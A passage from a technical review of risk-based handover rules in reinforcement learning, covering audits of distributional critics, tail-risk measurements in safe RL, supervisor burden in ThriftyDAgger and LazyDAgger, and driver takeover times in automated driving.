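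The refutation rates alone don't show that critics are least accurate where they predict the most risk, because small predictions lie within the noise and are hard to refute. Prasad shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among the audited states, and the tests still refuted 81% of the largest ones. The rate for the real predictions was 79%, so the critics had assigned their largest trade-offs to states no better than chance.

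The lack of confirmations could mean the tests were too weak. Prasad checked this by training QR-DQN agents on a ten-step corridor with known risks. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin toss that gives 0.5 plus or minus a visible amount. Both options always have the same mean, so they can differ only in risk.

On this task the tests confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%). The four exceptions were states where the coin toss had no stakes. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92. In a second version with much smaller stakes, between 0.05 and 0.4, the tests confirmed 96% to 100% of the real differences at each stake size. The tests therefore work, and the same type of critic can learn risk when the task contains a clear risk.

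The coin toss in the control goes badly half the time, so the agent sees plenty of bad outcomes. The control therefore does not test whether a critic can learn a 2% chance of disaster, which is the kind of risk a handover rule is meant to catch.

### Choosing the safer action

Prasad also tested whether the predicted tails led to better choices, using only states in the top 2% of the rankings where the rollouts showed a clear difference in CVaR between the two actions. The table shows how often each way of ranking the actions picked the one whose worst 10% of outcomes were actually better.

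| Critic and game | States | Ranking by CVaR | Ranking by mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, the QR-DQN critics' tail estimates were clearly useful. In Seaquest, they picked the better action in only 12 of 35 states, and a coin toss would do that badly less than 5% of the time. The chosen action's true CVaR was on average 0.65 below the better action's, compared with 0.30 when ranking by mean. IQN's tail estimates also helped in Breakout (79% against 42%) but were misleading in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no rule for predicting which games the estimates would help in.

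The samples are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results still matter for relative handover rules such as SAILR's, which compare the agent's action with the fallback's. If that comparison is wrong two times in three, as it was in Seaquest, such a rule would often give control to the more dangerous option. Prasad's test differs from a handover, though, because the same agent continued after both actions, whereas a fallback may stay in control for many steps.

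### Doomed states

The clearest errors occurred in Breakout after the ball was lost. All 2,000 rollouts of both actions gave exactly the same total, so no risk remained, but the critics predicted wide distributions that crossed each other, with a predicted gap as large as 0.44. Prasad audited 70 states from the top of the QR-DQN rankings for Breakout, and 14 were of this kind.

In a doomed state, an error in the shape of the predicted distribution can also cause an error in a handover rule. Because the outcome is certain, CVaR equals the mean, so a critic that adds false spread around a correct mean always overstates the tail risk. Handing over control is also pointless in such a state, since the fallback can't recover the ball either.

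The errors persisted as the agents played better. In Breakout, the QR-DQN agents' average score rose from 8.6 after 500,000 training steps to 14.4 after 3 million, while the share of refuted predictions went from 81% to 83%. Agents with higher scores did not make fewer false predictions than the others. Agents trained in the same way from different random starting points predicted trade-offs in different places. When one agent predicted a large trade-off, the other four typically reproduced only 3.8% of its size, as expected if the predictions came from accidents of training rather than from the game.

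Prasad also audited a QR-DQN agent that other developers had trained on full-size Breakout, where it scored about 400. The tests refuted all 14 of its largest predictions. This agent had trained without sticky actions, so the test conditions differed from its training conditions. On full-size Seaquest, a similar agent predicted such small trade-offs that the tests could refute only two of 14.

### Repairs that did not work

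The first of three repairs Prasad tried was to train agents to choose actions by the CVaR of the worst 25% of outcomes, on the theory that agents learn the tail better if they use it to make decisions. The tests refuted 88% to 98% of these agents' largest predictions and confirmed none.

The second was to average the quantiles of five networks. The refuted share fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Eight trade-offs in Breakout passed the confirmation test, and none did in the other two games. Averaging reduces false spread that differs between networks. The more pessimistic pooled ensembles that Stachowicz and Levine use would keep more of that spread.

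The third was recalibration, which rescales the predicted gaps without changing their order. Prasad fitted the best rescaling on one set of states and tested it on another. On the corridor it worked well and kept 98–99% of the real trade-offs. On the three games, the only rescaling that reduced refutations shrank the largest predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the rescaled critic no longer predicted any real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the critics are uninformative about risk, since rescaling can't add missing information.

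That conclusion partly reflects the games. The confirmation tests suggest that they contain almost no trade-offs under these agents. If so, shrinking the predictions towards zero is the right correction, and there was little for the critics to predict. The Seaquest choices are stronger evidence against the critics, because the actions there did differ in CVaR and the critics usually ranked them in the wrong order.

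The network design does not seem to be the obstacle. When Prasad trained the same architecture directly on the true distributions, which are never available in normal training, it could fit them.

### Critics tested where the answer is known

Other tests from 2026 gave better results. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained critics on a small machine-replacement problem whose true distributions are known. The goal was to minimise the CVaR of cost over the worst 10% of outcomes. The best policy has a CVaR of 18.50, and the risk-neutral policy has one of 20.08.

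The paper's own method, FlowIQN, is a flow critic, which starts from a random number and moves it in small steps, each computed by a network, until it becomes a sample of the return. Training usually pairs starting numbers with target returns at random. FlowIQN sorts both before pairing them, so that low starting numbers always lead to low returns. The table compares FlowIQN with the same critic without sorting, an earlier flow critic called Value Flows, and two older designs. Tail error is the average absolute error of the predicted quantiles in the worst 10%, at the state where the agent has to decide.

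| Critic | Runs that found the best policy | Tail error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C51 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| IQN | 6 of 6 | 5.3 |
| FlowIQN | 5 of 6 | 7.8 to 8.3 |
| Value Flows | 5 of 6 | 8.6 |
| Flow critic without sorting | 0 of 6 | 48.1 to 49.4 |

IQN found the best policy every time even though its tail error was more than three times the difference in CVaR between the two policies. This can happen if the errors affect both actions similarly and so largely cancel when the actions are compared, but they wouldn't cancel in a handover rule that compares one estimate with a fixed cutoff. The error in CVaR can't exceed the tail error, so C51's estimate was within about 1.3 of the true value, but IQN's could have been off by up to 5.3. With a bound of 20, an error that large could trigger a false handover for an action with a true CVaR of 18.

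Groom and colleagues also tested critics on a simulated robot arm. They froze the arm's policy, trained each critic to predict its returns, and compared the predictions with 200 rollouts from each of 1,578 state-action pairs. C51 was again the most accurate, with a typical error of 12.2, followed by IQN at 16.7, FlowIQN at 18.6 and Value Flows at 54.2. These errors cover the whole distribution, and only 20 of each pair's 200 rollouts fall in the worst 10%, so the test provides little evidence about rare disasters.

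Critics did much better here and on Prasad's corridor than in the three games, most likely because these tasks contain large risks that the agent meets often. In a game with almost no real trade-offs, any predicted trade-off is noise, and ranking states by its size selects the largest noise. The machine-replacement problem is also small enough for the data to include many outcomes of the same action, so training could draw new targets repeatedly. Prasad suggests that the errors come from learning from predictions while the policy is still changing. That alone can't explain them, because the corridor agents trained in the same way and learned the risks accurately.

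Repeated outcomes matter especially for FlowIQN. Groom and colleagues warn that when each recorded step shows only one next state, as in most stored data, their critic averages the quantiles for the possible next states and underestimates the spread. Suppose action A leads to a safe state with probability 0.98 and otherwise to a state with a guaranteed cost of 100. Every cost quantile is 0 for the safe state and 100 for the other, so the weighted average is 2 at every quantile level. The critic would predict a guaranteed cost of 2, the same as for action B, and a rule with a CVaR cutoff of 20 would fail to hand over control. The problem does not arise if each action always leads to the same next state.

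### The tail of whole episodes

An agent can meet its average safety target and still have very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured this in October 2026 for *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten to estimate CVaR at the 10% level.

The first tests covered five standard methods that limit average cost, on three tasks where a robot has to navigate around hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. On the simplest task, constrained policy optimization kept its average cost over all episodes to 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139.

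Stricter training did not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs with stronger constraints, including runs whose 32-quantile critic penalised actions by their predicted CVaR. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing the task, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130.

The tail was much easier to control on tasks where robots run under a speed limit. A method that combines a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration kept the tail within budget in every run on three of four running tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. Penalising the average predicted cost instead of CVaR also kept every run within budget on the two running tasks where it was tested. These results therefore don't show that the learned tail was accurate, or even needed. A Gaussian critic of the kind discussed earlier kept the tail within budget on two running tasks,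 but its return was negative on one of them. On a third, its worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 180.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. Such episodes were common on the running tasks, but on the navigation tasks they were rare, or the robot was safe only because it achieved little.

They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, with a single training run for each setting.

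| Hazards | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 63% | 397 |

The share of episodes over budget and the CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, sometimes moved in opposite directions. With two hazards, the robot exceeded its budget less often than with one, but its CVaR was almost three times as high. Going from 8 to 16 hazards reduced the share of episodes over budget and more than doubled the CVaR. Rules based on the two measures could therefore treat the same pair of situations in opposite ways. Each CVaR is based on ten episodes from one policy, so the individual values are rough.

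These measurements describe policies, not the accuracy of any critic. Tetteh and Fleming stress that a critic's tail and an episode's tail are not interchangeable, because the critic predicts discounted cost from a given state and action. Suppose a 1,000-step episode costs 139 in total, spread evenly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost-to-go at the start is only about 14. A perfect critic with a cutoff of 25 would not trigger a handover, even though the episode will cost more than five times its budget.

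### From comparing actions to crossing a cutoff

Prasad's refutation rates measure how often the critic exaggerated the difference in shape between two actions' outcome distributions, which is different from how often a handover would be false. A handover usually depends on whether one action's tail exceeds a cutoff, and an exaggerated gap of 0.2 may not matter if the cutoff is far away. A critic can also pass the audit but fail to flag dangerous actions. Suppose two actions each have a 2% chance of costing 100, and the critic predicts a certain cost of 2 for both. The critic predicts no trade-off and the rollouts find none, but the handover rule misses both dangers.

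The audit is also much more informative about false alarms than about missed risks, because the confirmation tests found no real trade-offs in the games for the critics to miss. The results support the view that critics can indicate risk where none exists, and that higher scores or rescaling won't necessarily fix this, but they don't show how often a critic misses a rare disaster.

A critic's error in the level of returns can be larger than its error in the shape of their distribution. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares critics with rollouts of a frozen policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. IQN's predicted distribution was about twice as wide as the true one. Its predicted mean return was 74 too low, more than four times the true standard deviation, so the range meant to contain the middle 80% of outcomes contained only 5%. With both distributions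 centered on their means, the range contained 97%. A test that compares only shapes would miss most of this error, but all of it would affect a handover rule with a fixed cutoff.

The shift occurs because these critics train two networks and learn from the lower of the two predicted returns to avoid overoptimism. They therefore tend to underestimate returns, so a cutoff set without calibration would tend to cause false handovers. The calibration methods described earlier can remove a constant shift.

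Safety critics need their own test because they learn a different quantity and train on different targets. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. Their critic estimates the worst violation that will follow an action if the agent then acts as safely as possible, and accepts the action if the estimate is zero or below. They ran trained policies on five simulated tasks and labelled a step unsafe if any violation occurred at that step or later in the episode.

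In two of the tasks, the critic flagged 9% and 20% of steps although no violations occurred. The table shows the other three tasks. Its last two columns follow from the published error rates and show what would happen if every flagged step triggered a handover.

| Task | Unsafe steps passed | Safe steps flagged | Deferral rate | Handovers on unsafe steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone on a straight course | 26% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
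| Car on a circular course | 13% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Four-legged robot on a circular course | 22% | 31% | 43% | 47% |

A rule like this would take control for a third or more of all steps and still miss between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe ones. But the labels can overstate or understate an action's risk. A violation late in an episode makes every earlier step count as unsafe, including steps where a good policy could still have avoided it. An action with a 2% chance of disaster counts as safe if no disaster follows. Keswani and colleagues note that the errors reflect the policy's later actions as well as the critic. The critic also helped choose the actions, which favours those whose danger it underestimates.

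### An audit of the handover rule itself

Prasad's restarts could answer the question if the audit measured absolute risk. A tester would freeze the agent, the fallback and the cutoff, save states while the combined system runs, and restart from each state a few thousand times with the agent's proposed action. After that action, the rollouts would have to match the critic's discounting and the controller it was set up to evaluate, whether that is the agent alone, the agent with the handover rule still on, or the fallback. The tester could then compare the measured CVaR or violation probability with the bound and count false and missed handovers directly.

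A second set of rollouts, starting with the fallback in control, would show whether each handover reduced the risk. This would separate late or useless handovers from good ones, which was not possible with the *Recovery RL* results.

With 2,000 rollouts, the standard error of CVaR at the 5% level is about 6 for action A, which is small enough to place its CVaR of 40 above a bound of 20. A similar gamble with a CVaR of 25 would need about 8,000 rollouts to be two standard errors above the bound.

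Missed handovers take the most computing to find because they are scattered among the many states where the rule did not fire. In the earlier example, where 1% of states were dangerous and the rule caught 90% of them, a tester would have to check about 940 states where the rule did not fire to find one miss, which takes 1.9 million rollouts at 2,000 per state. Prasad's whole study used 9.6 million rollouts and cost less than $9 in computing time, so this is affordable for small games but may not be for a detailed driving simulator. A tester could find misses faster by working backwards from recorded crashes, but the share of misses among those states would differ from the share in normal operation.

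The audit would also need a control with rare disasters. Replacing the coin toss in Prasad's corridor with a 2% chance of a large loss would show whether a critic can learn such a risk and how many disasters its training data must include first. A tester can restore a physical robot's state only approximately and run far fewer repeats from it, so most of this evidence would have to come from simulators.

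## Experiments with human supervisors: budgets, workload and timing

An automatic fallback can act within one time step and performs the same at the hundredth handover as at the first. A human supervisor has to notice the request, stop what they are doing and work out what is going on before acting. They can usually help only one robot at a time, and their performance changes with workload. These limits affect how often and how early a handover rule should fire.

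### Supervisor burden

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor during an episode as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of handovers to the human, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the human and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. Both times are in steps.

The companion paper *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that compares ten two-step interventions with two ten-step interventions. If each switch takes five steps, $L$ is 10, and the burden is $10 \times (10+2) = 120$ steps for the short interventions and $2 \times (10+10) = 40$ for the long ones. The deferral rate doesn't show this difference because the human acts for 20 steps in both cases.

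The formula leaves out time spent watching. If the supervisor has to monitor the robot between requests, the true burden is the whole episode.

### ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger trains a robot by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A person demonstrates the task, the robot learns to copy them, and the person's later interventions become new training data. Its handover rule is close to a violation-probability rule, however. A critic $\hat Q$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes its proposed action and then continues alone. The risk is

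$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a).$$

The discount factor is 0.9999, so success 175 steps away keeps 98% of its value. The critic therefore gives much more weight to distant outcomes than the one in the *Recovery RL* maze, where the discount factor was 0.5. Failure here means not finishing the task, which may be harmless.

A separate test measures novelty. Five networks learn from different resamples of the demonstrations, and the novelty score is the variance of their output actions. The human takes over if either the risk or the novelty is too high. Hoque and colleagues use both tests because the risk estimate is reliable only near states the critic has trained on, and the novelty test misses states that are familiar but difficult, such as when the robot must place a ring over a peg.

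The designer chooses the share of steps on which the robot may request help. With a budget of 1%, the cutoff for each score is its 99th percentile over the states the robot has already visited. Each score has its own 1% budget, so together they can trigger requests in up to 2% of those states. The robot regains control only when its risk is below the median for visited states and its proposed action is close to the human's.

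In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with a person intervening by keyboard. The interactive methods, which let a person intervene, started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps. The method that learned only from demonstrations had 45, to make up for the missing interventions. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, hands control to the person when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the human's. With HG-DAgger, the person watches continuously and decides when to intervene. The last column of the table excludes the initial demonstrations.

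| Method | Success alone | Success with help available | Handovers in training | Training steps under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 24% | | | |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17 of 20 | 334 | 15% |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11 of 20 | 82 | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 20 of 20 | 124 | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20 of 20 | 84 | 42% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 49% | 12 of 20 | 60 | 26% |
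| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 49% | 18 of 20 | 87 | 9% |

The 1% budget limited how often the robot called for help, but not how long the human stayed in control. Because of the strict hand-back test, the human controlled 42% of training steps. ThriftyDAgger's burden on the human was lower than SafeDAgger's only if switching to the human and back took more than about ten steps, and it was higher than LazyDAgger's for any switching time. ThriftyDAgger also gave the robot about four times as many human actions to learn from as LazyDAgger did, which may explain part of its higher success rate.

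The risk test performed poorly by itself. With help available, the robot still failed in eight of 20 episodes, and it requested help only 12 times in total. Each version used a separately trained policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the test's effect. But it suggests that a learned probability of failure can stay low when the robot is about to fail, and that a separate check for unfamiliar states is worth having.

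In a physical test, a surgical robot used camera images to route a cable around four pegs. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 for HG-DAgger and none for demonstrations only. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15 attempts with six interventions, but the human took 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger. Software kept the robot from touching the pegs, so the risk was again task failure, not damage. In a simulated block-stacking task, however, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 52% of attempts, compared with 56% for HG-DAgger.

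### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues also tested the rule with ten participants, who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. Participants played a card-matching game until a chime signalled a request for help. They then helped the waiting robots in order and returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game. Each participant used all four methods in random order, with 350 steps per method.

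| Method | Handovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs than with the next best method. Participants also reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They complained that SafeDAgger interrupted them repeatedly in very similar situations.

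Even with ThriftyDAgger, three robots kept the supervisor busy for 179 of 350 steps, or 51% of the time. At the same rate, six robots would need 359 steps of help in a 350-step session, not counting time spent switching. Each robot also sat idle for an average of 26 steps while waiting for help. The waiting did no harm in this task, but a moving car can't sit idle until a supervisor is free.

The study is good evidence that fewer, longer interventions are easier on people. It is weaker evidence about the risk estimate, because it doesn't include random requests at the same rate and the methods it compares differ in several ways.

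### The flaw in a budget-based cutoff

A budget sets how often the robot may call for help but doesn't limit the risk it takes alone. Suppose the designer's bound is a 1% chance of failure and the budget is 1% of steps. If a well-trained robot's risk never exceeds 0.1%, it still hands over control on the riskiest 100 of every 10,000 steps, and all of those handovers are false alarms. If a poorly trained robot exceeds the bound on 500 of every 10,000 steps, it hands over 100 of them and handles the other 400 itself. That last number may be lower in practice, because one intervention can cover several dangerous steps in a row.

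ThriftyDAgger updates its cutoffs after every episode, which can hide an increase in danger. If conditions become more dangerous, a fixed cutoff produces more requests, which alerts the operator. An updated cutoff instead rises with the risk until the request rate is back near the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer operators may be available. The robot would then handle riskier states alone at night, even though the work is no safer.

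It is safer to use calibration to set the cutoff from the bound, and then measure how much human time the rule requires. If the staff can't handle all the requests, the designer can slow the robots down, run fewer of them or hire more supervisors. Raising the cutoff would also solve the staffing problem, but it would mean accepting more risk.

### Separate cutoffs for taking and returning control

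When the estimated risk is close to a single cutoff, small errors in the estimate can switch control back and forth at almost every step. LazyDAgger prevents this by using a higher cutoff for taking control from the robot and a lower one for returning it. Household thermostats use the same kind of gap, called hysteresis, to avoid switching the heating on and off constantly.

For example, suppose the robot's true risk is exactly at the cutoff and each estimate has an independent random error. With a single cutoff, the human takes over about 250 times in 1,000 steps, for an average of two steps each time. If the robot regains control only when the estimate is two standard deviations below the cutoff, the human takes over only about 22 times, but for about 44 steps each time, so the human's share of steps rises from 50% to 96%. If switching to the human and back takes ten steps, the human's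 workload, including switching time, falls from 3,000 steps to about 1,200. If switching took no time, the workload would nearly double, from 500 steps to about 960.

LazyDAgger's scores measure disagreement with the human rather than tail risk. Before a handover, a classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the human's. Once the human is in control, the system can compare the two actions directly, so it does not need the classifier to decide when to hand back. A tail-risk rule has no such check. It has to estimate the risk of returning control to the robot, since the current risk may be low only because the human is acting.

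On three simulated walking and running tasks, with trained policies used in place of human supervisors, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% fewer times than SafeDAgger. On the first task, it burdened the supervisor less than SafeDAgger regardless of how long a switch took. On the second and third, it did so only if each switch took more than 4.3 and 7.6 steps, respectively.

A person supervised the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth, align and fold fabric. LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. SafeDAgger succeeded in two of ten, with 53 switches and 34 human actions, and often failed because it ended interventions too soon. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not request help despite a large difference between its action and the human's. Lowering the hand-back cutoff can't prevent such missed handovers.

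### Scores that adapt as the agent learns

Later work has tried to improve the score that triggers requests for human help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that novelty scores can keep triggering requests in situations the agent has already mastered. Their method, AIM, trains a critic to output 1 for agent actions that differ too much from the expert's and −1 for the expert's own actions. The critic also learns from its predictions for later states, so the score can rise before a mistake. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions get high scores.

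In simulated driving, each method could use 2,000 steps of expert help. Agents trained with AIM completed 82% of test drives alone, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without learning from later states, AIM's success rate dropped to 57%. The expert controlled 24% of training steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's better result did not come from deferring less. In a grid-world task, AIM did better with less help, reaching 63% success with about 400 expert steps, compared with 42% with 2,000 steps.

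The results show that AIM requested more useful lessons, but they don't show that its requests prevented accidents. Its score measures disagreement with an expert, and many disagreements are harmless. The cutoff is still the 95th percentile of scores over the states the agent has visited, so it has the same flaw as ThriftyDAgger's budget. The experts were neural networks that responded immediately, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human participants as a limitation.

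Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a fixed cutoff on a combined risk score. Their system, RAIL, monitors three signs of danger in simulated driving: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and unusual laser-sensor readings. It scales each from 0 to 1 and combines them as

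$$1 - (1-0.3\,r_{\text{steer}})(1-0.4\,r_{\text{collision}})(1-0.3\,r_{\text{sensor}}).$$

When the score exceeds 0.3, RAIL blends the agent's action with that of an automatic safety controller, such as one that brakes harder. A human can override the result at any time as a further layer of protection.

The score is not a CVaR or a calibrated violation probability. It reaches only 0.71 even when all three warning signs are at their maximum. A maximal steering fault with no other warning sign gives exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the cutoff.

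When Wasif and colleagues injected false control signals, human takeovers occurred in 37% of the affected episodes with RAIL and 74% with the best earlier method. The success rates were 68% and 62%. In ordinary driving, both methods succeeded in 85% of episodes. Removing time to collision, the simplest of the three signs, lowered RAIL's success rate the most, to 67%, compared with 78% without the steering sign and 83% without the sensor sign. The paper describes no study with participants and lists more evaluation of workload among its plans for future work.

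### Supervisors who get tired

A supervisor's error rate can rise during a shift, so the fallback's risk in the break-even rule is not constant. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for this in FALCON, a system that divides images between an AI classifier and a person. This is a classification task, so a decision about one image does not change the next image. However, each image sent to the person changes their state by adding to their workload.

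In the simulation, a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns when to hand an image to the person based on the image itself and how many images the person has already handled. It also keeps the person's total share of the work within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work between the AI and the person. FALCON models human fatigue, which helped most when fatigue was severe. On a data set with 100 kinds of image, FALCON scored 72.4% and the best rival 67.4% when people tired quickly, compared with 79.6% and 78.8% when people stayed accurate throughout.

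All the human answers were simulated, but one test used a published fatigue curve for radiologists, whose performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If we treat these figures as accuracies, an AI with a 30% chance of error on an image should hand it to a fresh radiologist, who has a 22% chance of error, but not to a tired one, who has a 34% chance. An unnecessary handover early in the shift also makes the radiologist less reliable when a handover is needed later.

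If the agent is too dangerous to act alone, a tired supervisor should be replaced by a rested one rather than given fewer handovers. FALCON assumes that only the images a person handles make them tired, that every image is equally tiring, and that people don't recover within a session. But a supervisor who has to watch a robot between requests can also tire from watching.

### How early the warning must come

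Most of these experiments avoid the problem of late takeovers. The ring simulation paused until the person pressed a key, and LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause the task during a switch. Research on automated driving provides measurements for tasks that can't be paused.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. In one large collection of results, the mean time from a request to the driver's first deliberate input was 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures understate how slow some drivers are because each value is the average for a whole experimental condition, as *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) notes about similar data. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic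 Driving*, cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for individual drivers in non-critical situations.

A takeover continues after the driver's first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides it into two stages. Across 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The slowest reaction took 5.55 seconds, and the longest time to regain control was 21.2 seconds.

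The two averages add up to seven seconds, the same warning time that *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* adopted after earlier studies had tested five to eight seconds. But a warning based on the average is too late for many drivers. We can roughly estimate how many from the published means and standard deviations if we assume that the time to regain control has a lognormal distribution (a common skewed shape) and doesn't depend on reaction time.

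| Warning before the last chance to act | Drivers in control in time |
| --- | --- |
| 7 seconds | 61% |
| 12 seconds | 94% |
| 17 seconds | 99% |

If drivers prevent nine in ten crashes when they take control in time and none otherwise, a 7-second warning prevents about 55% of crashes and a 12-second warning about 85%. The manoeuvre itself takes additional time. These numbers are only a guide, since drivers react faster in urgent situations. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that faster reactions came with rougher and generally poorer control, so they do not fully make up for a late warning. Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they are doing something else, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*.

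To give a 12-second warning at ten decisions per second, a safety critic must detect danger 120 steps ahead. With a cutoff of 0.15, as in the *Recovery RL* maze, a perfect critic gives that much warning of a crash that is certain to happen only if its discount factor is above 0.984. For a crash with a 50% chance, the discount factor must be above 0.990. But in *Recovery RL*, raising the discount factor too far made the critic estimate high risk almost everywhere.

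The sensors also limit the warning time. RAIL's simulated laser sensor has a range of 60 metres, so at 20 metres per second a stationary obstacle comes into range three seconds before impact. A better critic cannot give a longer warning from that sensor alone.

Warning much earlier causes more false handovers, because many dangers that look possible 12 seconds ahead disappear without any action. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may also mistake early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they ignore them. They find that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, but get worse when the time becomes unnecessarily long. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

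An automatic fallback can slow the vehicle or keep it in its lane while the person takes over. If it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, a slow human response causes delay but not a crash. Without such a fallback, a rule with a short warning time cannot rely on a human, however accurate its risk estimate is.

### Evidence from vehicles on the road

Real vehicles do not always give enough warning. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lanes. Almost no driver could react in that time, so safety depended on the driver noticing the problem before the request.

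Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision. They analyzed only the 6,206 cases in which the driver stayed in the same lane or behind the same car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

Danger often increased after the handover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A handover should therefore not count as a success as soon as the human has control. These figures don't show that the takeovers made things worse, because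 nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed in control.

None of these studies documents a deployed system that hands over control when an estimated CVaR or violation probability exceeds a cutoff. Hoque and colleagues mention Waymo and Plus One Robotics as companies that need to decide when robots should get human help, but do not describe how either company decides. A company could still use such a rule without it appearing in these studies, since Wang and Zhou note that they could not access some internal states of factory-installed systems.

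Disengagement counts also can't be used to tell whether the system estimated tail risk. The main analysis excluded more than 60% of the takeovers in the original recordings because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, or because the context was unclear. Drivers initiated many of the remaining takeovers. The count therefore mixes planned manoeuvres, driver caution and system limits.
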